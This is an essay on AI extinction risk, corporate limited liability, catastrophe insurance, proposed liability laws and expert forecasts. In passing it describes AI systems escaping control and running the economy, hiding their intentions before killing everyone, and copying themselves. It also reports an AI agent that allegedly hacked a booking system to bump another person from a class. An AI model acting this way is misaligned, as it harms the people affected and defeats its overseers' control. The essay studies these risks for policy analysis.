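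In September 2026, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed slower AI development. The next month, Anthropic listed human extinction as a risk in its filing for investors.

That warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because the company had a legal reason to include it and it doesn't quantify the danger. The first-day rise in the share price is no more informative, since the risk of extinction gives buyers no reason to prefer other shares.

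### Why do they go ahead?

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that many of these people don't quite believe what they say. In 2015, warning that AI could end the world could attract attention and funding, and people could repeat the arguments without picturing their friends and family dying. A danger that people don't feel won't restrain them. Fermi joked about the end of the world because he thought the idea was absurd, and Altman's remark about great companies may have been a similar joke. But this explanation is hard to test, because a skeptic can call any frank statement insincere.

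The site also lists inventors and scientists who harmed themselves. An experimental rocket engine killed the rocketry pioneer Max Valier in 1930, and Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker who questioned whether cigarettes cause lung cancer, died of colon cancer. These are selected cases, and Fisher's is weak because, if smokers get colon cancer 39% more often than other people, smoking accounts for only about 28% of the cases among smokers (0.39/1.39). Midgley and Fisher also seem to have misjudged the danger, so they are better examples of disbelief than of people knowingly risking their lives.

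A leader may instead believe in the danger and think that their own company reduces it. In that case, Amodei's 10% to 25% is the risk he expects from the whole industry, and he may think it would be higher without Anthropic. Frisch reasoned similarly about Germany. This explains better than disbelief why someone would give a high estimate and keep working. The reasoning can still rest on a mistake, as the scientists' fear of a German bomb did, and not every company can be safer than its rivals. People at AI companies now often say that China would otherwise build powerful AI first. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that they didn't say so when OpenAI began, so the argument can't explain why they started, though it could still be a good reason to continue.

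Musk says he held back until he decided AI would happen with or without him. If that's true, fear did restrain him for as long as he thought holding back would make a difference.

Some leaders may accept the gamble. By the break-even formula, a founder who adds a 10% risk of extinction needs a gain worth a ninth of what they would lose by dying, and one who adds 25% needs a gain worth a third. More money might not be worth that much to a billionaire, but many extra years of life or a place in history might be. Musk's wish to be alive to see it suggests a motive of this kind.

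A few people go further and don't regard human extinction as much of a loss. The AI pioneer Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all. In one account of a quarrel with Musk, Google co-founder Larry Page defended a future in which many kinds of intelligence compete and the best one wins. Being in danger themselves gives people with such views less reason to hold back than it gives others.

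Of these explanations, confidence in one's own company best fits leaders who publicly give high estimates of the danger, such as Amodei. Disbelief may be more common among those who rarely discuss it. But most of the evidence is quotations chosen by critics, and a leader would go ahead under any of these explanations.

### Have the companies asked for limits on everyone?

The explanations do differ in what a leader should want from governments. Someone who doesn't believe in the danger has no safety reason to want limits, and someone who hopes AI will extend their life wants it soon. But a leader who keeps going only because rivals would otherwise get ahead should welcome a rule that slows everyone down. Barnett therefore looked for lobbying, and he expected even a company trapped by competition to keep racing until such a rule existed. So Anthropic's enormous spending commitments don't count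 against its sincerity, since a trapped company and an eager one would both make them.

For years, a good deal of evidence supported Barnett's doubts. In 2023, leading figures in AI research called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly on their own, but the labs went on to train more powerful systems. In 2025, *If Anyone Builds It* complained that people who really feared both a Chinese victory and their own victory would at least raise the idea of an international treaty.

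The statements of September 2026 are the best evidence that some leaders do feel trapped. That month's White House accord sets no limit on speed, and it would be useful to know whether any of their companies asked for one.

So far, the leaders have passed Barnett's test only in what they say. They would pass it more convincingly if they lobbied for a specific, binding limit that delayed their own next model as well as their rivals'. But a company's failure to lobby wouldn't prove that it was content to race. Its leaders might want a common limit but think that asking for one would change nothing, as Musk thought about holding back alone.

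## Which AI catastrophes would leave owners better off than their victims?

Many of the AI catastrophes people warn about would leave survivors, who might include the owners of the company responsible. Whether those owners end up better off than the victims depends on what the owners still have afterwards and whether anyone can make them hand it over.

| Catastrophe | Example | What happens to the owners | Can victims collect? | Does limited liability matter? |
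|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the company can pay for | An AI agent breaks into a payroll company and does $2 billion of damage | Their company pays and their shares lose value | Yes, if they win in court | No |
| Harm greater than the company's assets | Someone uses an AI system to design a virus that kills 500,000 people, a loss of $5 trillion at $10 million a life | They lose the company but keep their other wealth | In part | Yes |
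| Collapse of the legal order | An AI-guided attack cuts off a continent's electricity for years, and courts and banks close | They may keep land and supplies, but not a usable financial fortune | No | No |
| Loss of control without mass death | AI systems spread to computers around the world and run the economy, and nobody can switch them off | They live under the same AI systems as everyone else | Probably not | Hardly |
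| Seizure of power | A company's leaders use obedient AI systems to take over the government | The leaders gain, but other shareholders may lose everything | No, because the leaders control the courts | No |
| Extinction | AI systems kill everyone | They die | No | No |

Limited liability mainly matters when the harm exceeds the company's assets and the courts still work. After the virus in the table, the owner from the earlier example, with a $100 billion company and $50 billion elsewhere, would keep the $50 billion. Without limited liability, the owner would lose that too, but the victims would gain little, since the money available to them would rise only from 2% to 3% of their loss.

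After a collapse, owners could be much better off than other survivors, because rich people can buy remote land, food and guards in advance. While the courts were closed, victims couldn't claim any of this under any liability rule. But owners would still lose most of their wealth, because shares and bank balances have value only while other people honor them. That gives owners a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the law. If the courts reopened after a year or two, victims could sue, and limited liability would matter again.

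Losing control of an AI system needn't kill anyone. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists loss of control as a critical safety incident separately from catastrophic harm. If an escaped system crashed a bank, the bank could sue the developer for an ordinary financial loss. But if AI systems took over most decisions about the economy, everyone would lose control of those decisions at once. Courts compensate particular people for particular injuries, so it's hard to see what they would award for that.

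A seizure of power is the only catastrophe in the table that could leave the people responsible richer and more powerful. Trout quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who warns of "a world government dictatorship" if one company gains a decisive lead and turns its economic power into political control. The chance of such power could also make a founder less careful about other dangers. Suppose the founder who would accept a 4.8% risk of death for $5 billion also sees a 1% chance that the same step leads to absolute power, and values that power at $1 trillion. The expected gain rises from $5 billion to $15 billion, and the acceptable risk to 13%. A pension fund that holds shares in the company would have no such reason to hurry, because its members would be among the people the founder ruled.

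Liability can therefore fail even when a catastrophe falls short of extinction. Five of the six catastrophes leave survivors, but victims could count on collecting damages after only two of them. Someone who worries mostly about a seizure of power or a permanent loss of control has almost as little to gain from changing company law as someone who worries mostly about extinction.

### How many deaths could a leading company pay for?

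How much harm a company can pay for depends on its wealth and insurance. Weil estimates that insurers will cover at most about $10 billion. Trout found that the largest single policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, run to a few billion dollars, and that a company that combines several might get at most $20 billion in coverage. AI companies have much less coverage for a catastrophe. According to Trout, their existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. The policies also pay far less for any single accident than in total.

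The companies have become much richer since Trout asked which of them could survive a $20 billion liability. In mid-2025, he valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and thought such a liability might bankrupt it unless it could raise more money. When Anthropic went public in 2026, it ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion. It held $131 billion before the offering and raised nearly $118 billion from the offering and a sale of stock to seven technology companies, for a total of about $250 billion, less whatever it has spent since. OpenAI, whose position Trout found unclear, has put together a $122 billion funding round.

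The next table shows how many deaths each sum would cover at $10 million each, if there were no other damage to pay for.

| Source of money | Amount | Deaths covered |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance, by Weil's estimate | $10 billion | 1,000 |
| Insurance, by Trout's upper estimate | $20 billion | 2,000 |
| Anthropic's cash after its offering | About $250 billion | 25,000 |
| Spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers (Trout) | $1.1 trillion | 110,000 |
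| Anthropic's market value after its first day | $1.75 trillion | 175,000 |

Courts often award less than $10 million for a death, so the money might cover more people than this. But victims couldn't collect anything close to $1.75 trillion. A company's market value depends on its expected profits, and a company that had just killed thousands of people would lose customers, so its share price would fall. Its owners would lose money before any court ruled, but there would also be less left for the victims.

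Victims would also compete with the company's other creditors. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Suppose it went bankrupt with $250 billion, owed victims $1 trillion, and owed suppliers $400 billion for contracts it could no longer honor. If victims and suppliers shared the money in proportion to their claims, victims would get about $179 billion, or 18 cents on the dollar. Any lender with collateral would collect before either group.

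A leading company could therefore probably pay for an accident that killed a few thousand people, but not for one that killed a few hundred thousand. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which is nine times Anthropic's market value.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which frontier companies (developers of the most capable AI systems) would have to cover whatever one of them can't pay for a catastrophe. State insurance guaranty associations work this way when an insurer fails. Riskier companies would owe a larger share, under a formula based on things like computing power and revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, uses a similar method to decide what each bank pays.

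Suppose five companies have $0.5 trillion each, and one of them runs the 1% risk of a $5 trillion disaster from the first section. As before, the $20 billion safety program would reduce that company's expected losses by only $5 billion. With shared residual liability, each of the other four would also lose its $0.5 trillion in the disaster, so the program would reduce the five companies' combined expected losses by $25 billion. They would pay for the program if they could agree on how to split the cost.

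The company that runs the risk still has only $5 billion of its own at stake, so the scheme works only if the other four can see what it is doing and influence it. Friedman thinks companies would monitor each other, and might share safety tools, agree to outside audits and set up joint insurance funds, as large law firms have done. He suggests an exemption from antitrust law to let them cooperate. But companies racing each other keep much of their work secret, so monitoring would be hard unless the law forced them to disclose it.

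Sharing the bill could also make a careless company more careless, because others would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend all its own money before anyone else pays. He worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety breakthrough, so he also considers having the others help before the company runs out of money, with the help given as a loan. He also points out that this kind of carelessness already exists, but the public now bears the losses instead of the industry.

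In this example, even five companies together have only $2.5 trillion, enough to cover half of a $5 trillion loss or 5% of a $50 trillion one. The real amount would probably be smaller, because a disaster on that scale would also drive down the other companies' share prices. Friedman's scheme therefore raises the liability cap a great deal without removing it.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

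Reactor operators have faced the same problem for decades, since a bad enough accident would cost more than they own. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying much of the nuclear industry's system. AI developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, and nobody else would be liable. The developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap their total liability.

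Companies already pay too little, and their assets cap their liability even without a legal limit. Trout argues that lawmakers can improve on this by setting a legal cap well above what a company owns and requiring insurance. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. He also wants to keep premiums affordable because AI may bring large benefits.

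But doing less may be what the public needs. In Shavell's example, the electric utility shouldn't have built its nuclear plant if the expected harm exceeded the benefits. The $200 billion figure is also out of date, because Anthropic's cash alone now exceeds it. A cap at that level would protect a leading company from paying damages it could afford.

Trout's stronger argument is that nuclear insurers make their customers safer. Accidents are too rare for insurers to set prices from past claims, so American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect the plants. Another insurer, owned jointly by the power companies, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. When one power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them on to the company's board and the government regulator, and the company's chief executive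 and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Insurance could also correct for overconfidence. Trout thinks the developers who get furthest ahead are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. An insurer that estimates a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion claim will charge at least $200 million a year, whether or not the founder believes in the risk. But $200 million is small to a company with $250 billion, so the insurer's inspections and conditions would matter more than the premium.

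The insurer's liability is also capped. If its policy pays at most $20 billion, it loses the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $5 trillion one. It has good reason to demand precautions that prevent both, but no financial reason to demand precautions that only keep a $20 billion accident from becoming a $5 trillion one.

In his later article, Trout recommends a single specialized insurer, ideally owned by the AI developers together, that covers only catastrophic accidents. He would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since the developer would then be insuring itself. For disasters too large for any insurer, he would have the government charge each developer a premium based on its risk. Developers would pay in advance, so the premium would give them a reason to reduce even the risk of extinction or a collapse of the courts. But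 someone would first have to estimate those risks, and with billions of dollars at stake, developers would have reason to dispute the estimate.

### A model bill for catastrophic harm

Insurance does little good if companies don't expect to lose in court. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company that isn't liable for the harm it does has no reason to insure against it, and that if the law requires it to buy insurance anyway, the premiums won't reflect the true risk.

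The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures that would make liability much more certain. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, explains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims can't prove negligence without evidence that only a few companies have. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), also from the institute, presents a companion bill that would apply existing state product-liability laws to AI models.

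Parts of the model bill would also increase the money available to victims. If one developer builds on another's model, victims could collect full damages from either, so if a poor startup modified a rich company's model, they could still collect from the rich company. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years for harm it could reasonably have foreseen.

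The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who controls the company through day-to-day authority over its AI work. Read literally, the definition covers a founder who runs the company, though a court might read it more narrowly. If the founder is covered, victims could pursue the founder's houses and shares in other companies, which resembles LoPucki's controller liability. A parent company might avoid liability by leaving daily decisions to its subsidiary.

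The bill exempts passive investors and companies that only rent out computing power. So Amazon and Nvidia, which put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, would usually owe nothing for a disaster that OpenAI caused. The bill also doesn't require insurance or a minimum amount of capital. If OpenAI killed 500,000 people, the bill would make it easier for the victims' families to win in court, but would often do little to help them collect damages.

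### Who would be liable under current law?

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* gives a small example of how uncertain the law is. A man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The fault could lie with the user or with the companies that built the model, turned it into an agent or hosted it. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable if the courts consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means.

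This uncertainty weakens the incentive to be careful even if the company has plenty of money. If victims of the $5 trillion disaster had only a one-in-five chance of winning, the expected cost to the company with $0.5 trillion would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. Making sure that victims would win would therefore multiply the company's expected cost by five, while adding $1 trillion of shareholders' wealth in the first section only tripled it. The one-in-five chance is invented, but the example shows why reformers might reasonably start with the liability rule and leave limited liability for later.

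A European Union product-liability directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, though experts doubt that US law covers agents that act on their own.

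Members of Congress have offered several ways to fill that gap:

- In March 2026, a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act proposed that developers and companies using AI have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal court, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party.
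- Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, described by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill still in preparation, would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), reports that it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

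Congress hasn't passed any of these. Most concern whether a developer is liable, so they would have the most effect on harm that the company can pay for. Criminal liability and the emergency power could do more, because a founder whose company is bankrupt can still go to prison, and an order to stop a dangerous model takes effect before there are damages to pay. But both require a working government that the company hasn't taken over.

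By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have excused a developer from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for doing at least $1 billion of property damage. The exemption would have covered harm involving weapons of mass destruction, or conduct by an AI acting alone that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would have qualified only if it published a safety plan, followed it, reported on its tests, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. OpenAI argued that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, but Weil called it "pretty indefensible."

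At $10 million a life, 100 deaths come to $1 billion. OpenAI could pay that many times over, so limited liability would save its owners nothing in such a disaster. The Illinois bill, however, would have spared them the entire cost. For a rich company, such a law would be worth far more than limited liability until the harm approached the value of its assets.

The bill stalled in the state senate, which sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the day its fourth deadline ran out, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, the governor signed a different law, which requires large AI companies to have plans for reducing risk and to undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Weil has meanwhile worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers'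 liability.

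## How does the mix of catastrophe types change the force of the argument?

How much limited liability matters overall depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is. Someone who expects an AI-designed virus to kill half a million people has more reason to care about limited liability than someone who expects AI either to go well or to kill everyone.

### Adding up what the owners could lose

The simplest model has only bounded catastrophes and extinction. Let b be the chance of a bounded catastrophe and e the chance of extinction. Let A be the company's assets, W the owners' other wealth within reach of the courts, and X everything the owners would lose in an extinction, by their own valuation. If a bounded catastrophe does more harm than A + W could cover, the owners' expected private loss is

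with limited liability: b · A + e · X

without limited liability: b · (A + W) + e · X

Removing limited liability adds b · W and leaves the extinction term alone.

Suppose the company has $0.5 trillion and its owners have another $0.5 trillion. A bounded catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm. The owners value their loss in an extinction at $2 trillion, with $1 trillion for their wealth and $1 trillion for their lives. The table shows their expected loss for two invented pairs of probabilities.

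| | Mostly bounded | Mostly extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bounded catastrophe | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 10% |
| Expected loss from bounded catastrophe, with limited liability | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected loss from bounded catastrophe, without it | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss from extinction, under either rule | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Total with limited liability | $45 billion | $205 billion |
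| Total without it | $70 billion | $210 billion |
| Increase | 56% | 2% |

With these sums of money, the percentage increase depends only on how many times likelier a bounded catastrophe is than extinction. If that ratio is r, the increase is r / (r + 4), where 4 is X divided by A. The increase is 20% if the two are equally likely and 83% if a bounded catastrophe is twenty times likelier. It can't reach 100%, because removing limited liability only doubles what the owners can be made to pay. The percentages would be the same if both dangers were a hundred times less likely than in the table.

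The increase is smaller if the owners are more afraid of dying. If they valued their loss from extinction at $10 trillion, removing limited liability would raise their expected loss by only 20% in the mostly bounded case.

The percentages apply to decisions that carry both risks, such as whether to release a new system. In the mostly bounded case, a release with an expected gain of $60 billion is worthwhile for owners with limited liability but not for owners without it. In the mostly extinction case, limited liability changes the decision only for releases with an expected gain between $205 billion and $210 billion.

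If a precaution prevents only bounded catastrophes, removing limited liability doubles the precaution's value to the owners in both cases, from $25 billion to $50 billion or from $5 billion to $10 billion. A high chance of extinction therefore makes bounded catastrophes a smaller part of the risk the owners face, but limited liability is just as harmful in the catastrophes where it applies.

### The likelier catastrophe and the worse one

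In the mostly bounded case, five of the six percentage points of risk come from bounded catastrophes, so limited liability looks like a central problem when judged by probability.

Judged by expected harm, the bounded catastrophe looks minor compared with extinction. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost $82 quadrillion, or 16,400 times as much as the $5 trillion bounded catastrophe. A 1% chance of extinction then has an expected cost of $820 trillion, compared with $250 billion for a 5% chance of the bounded catastrophe, so extinction accounts for more than 99.9% of the expected harm. The two expected costs would be equal only if the chance of extinction were about three in a million. If each life is valued at only $100,000 and the bounded catastrophe still costs $5 trillion, extinction's share is 97%.

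Probability is the better measure of how often victims would gain from being able to sue shareholders, while expected harm is better for deciding which danger deserves the most attention. But a reform can be worthwhile even if it addresses only a tiny share of the total expected harm. If removing limited liability made owners careful enough to cut the chance of the bounded catastrophe from 5% to 4%, it would reduce expected harm by $50 billion.

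Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 1.6 million would also be worth $50 billion. The side effects of a reform could therefore matter more than its intended effect. If the reform slowed development by making capital more expensive, or gave the lead to less careful rivals, even a tiny change in the risk of extinction could outweigh the $50 billion.

Extinction accounts for a smaller share of expected deaths if the bounded catastrophe is very large. Suppose the bounded catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, or 820 million people. A 5% chance of it means 41 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance of extinction means 82 million, so extinction accounts for two-thirds of the total.

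Counting future people further raises extinction's share of the expected loss, because the population can recover from a bounded catastrophe but not from extinction. If another 100 billion people would otherwise have lived, the loss from extinction would be about 108 billion lives instead of 8.2 billion, and its share would rise from two-thirds to 96%. Barnett, who rejects arguments from the distant future, would presumably stay at two-thirds. Someone who discounts future lives heavily would end up in between.

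### What forecasters expect

Few surveys ask about extinction and lesser catastrophes separately. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, put both questions to experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons and to superforecasters, who have good records of predicting world events over short periods. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

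For AI alone, the median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% and of extinction at 3%. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a wide 95% confidence interval for the experts' extinction figure, from 0.49% to 10%.

Grace and colleagues' own 2023 survey is much larger but doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment. They asked each of 2,778 AI researchers one of three questions about these outcomes. The first asked for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," and the median of 1,321 answers was 5%. The second asked for the chance that the same outcomes would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and the median of 661 answers was 10%. The third limited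 the first question to the next hundred years, and the median of 655 answers was 5%.

Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than AI causing them in any way at all. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different researchers answered each question, but the wording probably affected their answers too. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme example from the tournament's organizers, who asked college graduates in different ways about existential risk from AI and got estimates that differed by a factor of nearly a million.

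The answers behind the medians also varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. When Kauk put the question to 241 language models, their median was 10%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement isn't good evidence about the danger, because the models probably learned their answers from people. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

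People who choose to attend events on the subject can be far more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event a slightly altered version of the question, and the median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%.

Researchers' opinions may also have changed since 2023, when 35% told Grace and colleagues that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

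### Newer forecasts of smaller disasters

The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who regularly make forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a survey from May and June 2026.

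Respondents to the survey estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The forecasters thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes.

It also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' answers depended heavily on how quickly AI improves by 2030:

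| Catastrophe happens by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute didn't publish a separate figure for extinction, so nobody can tell from this survey how many of the catastrophes would leave survivors.

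*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or the collapse of democracy around the world. If nobody takes additional precautions, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves. With practical precautions, their estimates for five risks were still above 10%.

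Adding these chances together would count some disasters twice, since an AI-designed virus could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The figures also look high next to LEAP's. LEAP's forecasters gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an event with a threshold of only 50 deaths. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while LEAP reports medians.

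Neither survey set its threshold at the point where limited liability starts to matter. The company in the model has $500 billion in assets, so it could cover a $100 billion loss, and its owners' other wealth would be safe with or without limited liability. A million deaths at $10 million each would cost $10 trillion, twenty times the company's assets. Saeri and colleagues count both as catastrophic, but limited liability would matter only in the second case.

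Some people estimate the chance of extinction alone. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put that chance at more than 10% over the next ten years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such numbers and that they make a wild claim seem scientific. She is right that nobody can calculate this chance from past cases. But anyone deciding whether to prioritize company law reform has to make some assumption about how likely extinction is compared with lesser disasters, even without putting a number on it.

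Longer lists of personal estimates are even harder to use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that some people use the word to mean extinction and others to mean permanent disempowerment.

### Two sets of forecasts in the model

The tournament gives the clearest figures for both kinds of catastrophe. Its catastrophe estimates include extinction, so subtracting the median extinction estimate from the median catastrophe estimate gives a rough chance of a catastrophe with survivors. That chance is 9% for the AI experts and 1.75% for the superforecasters. The next table uses the same sums of money as before, on the assumption that courts would still work after a tenth of humanity had died.

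| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with survivors | 9% | 1.75% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Owners' expected loss with limited liability | $105 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Owners' expected loss without it | $150 billion | $25.1 billion |
| Increase | 43% | 54% |

The AI experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet the percentages are close. This is because both groups thought a catastrophe with survivors was three to five times as likely as extinction, and that ratio determines the percentage. The two groups could therefore agree on how much limited liability distorts the owners' incentives while disagreeing about whether AI is dangerous enough to worry about. In dollars, though, removing limited liability would add about five times as much to the owners' expected loss under the experts' estimates as under the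 superforecasters'.

These forecasts cover the whole AI industry, whereas a company's owners would pay only for disasters their own company caused. If the company is responsible for a fifth of each risk, the dollar amounts its decisions affect fall to a fifth, but the percentages stay the same. The percentages change only if its share of one risk is larger than its share of the other.

The experts' 43% is much less certain than it looks. Suppose their 12% for all catastrophes is right, but the probability of extinction could be anywhere in its confidence interval, from 0.49% to 10%. Removing limited liability would then raise the owners' expected loss by 85% if the probability of extinction is 0.49%, but by only 5% if it is 10%. The same survey data could therefore be used to argue that limited liability is a major problem or a minor one.

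The tournament also left out bounded catastrophes that kill less than a tenth of humanity, such as the $5 trillion virus. Adding a 5% chance of such a catastrophe would raise the increase based on the experts' forecasts from 43% to 54%. Disasters that the company can pay for lower the increase, because they add the same amount to the owners' expected loss under both rules. A 62% chance of a $100 billion loss would add $62 billion to each total and lower the increase from 43% to 27%.

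Someone who agrees with the Anthropic researcher that extinction has a 10% chance still needs to estimate the chance of a bounded catastrophe. If that chance is 1%, removing limited liability raises the owners' expected loss by 2%, as in the first table. If it is 20%, the increase is 33%. The 20% estimate makes more sense for someone who expects AI to cause many lesser disasters before an extinction, and the 1% estimate for someone who thinks AI would hide its intentions until it could kill everyone at once.

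A more useful survey would have the same people estimate the chances of two outcomes. In the first, an AI disaster does more damage than the responsible company can pay for, but the courts can still make the company's owners pay. The second is human extinction caused by AI.

### When the risks affect each other

The model treats the owners' wealth as fixed, but a $5 trillion disaster could also cause a stock market crash. Suppose the crash halved the owners' other wealth. They would lose $0.25 trillion even with limited liability, and without it the courts could take only the remaining $0.25 trillion. In the mostly bounded case, removing limited liability would then raise their expected loss by 22%, from $57.5 billion to $70 billion, instead of by 56%. Owners with most of their money in shares therefore have more reason to fear a bounded catastrophe than the basic model implies, and limited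 liability protects them less.

A bounded catastrophe might also lead to extinction, for instance if an attack destroyed the institutions that kept dangerous AI under control. This makes little difference in the mostly bounded case. If every extinction began with a bounded catastrophe, the owners would survive to bear the financial loss in only four of the five percentage points, and the increase would fall from 56% to 50%.

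The opposite could happen too. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. In that case, the chance of extinction depends on whether a smaller disaster comes first, so b and e can't be set separately.

Rapid AI progress probably makes both bounded catastrophes and extinction more likely. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. If both kinds of catastrophe became five times as likely, removing limited liability would raise the owners' expected loss by the same percentage as before. But the chance of extinction might rise more, because a more capable AI could be better at killing everyone. That would make limited liability less important as AI improves.

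### When owners and the public disagree

Owners act on their own beliefs about the danger. Suppose an owner sees a 0.1% chance of a bounded catastrophe and no chance of extinction, while the public holds the estimates from the mostly bounded case, 5% for a bounded catastrophe and 1% for extinction. Removing limited liability doubles the owner's expected loss, but only from $0.5 billion to $1 billion. The public might have expected the reform to add $25 billion. The percentage increase is largest for owners who see no risk of extinction, even though the reform may hardly affect what they do.

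A poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) found that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists one owner, Elon Musk, at 10% to 30%, so we can't assume that owners always see less danger than the public.

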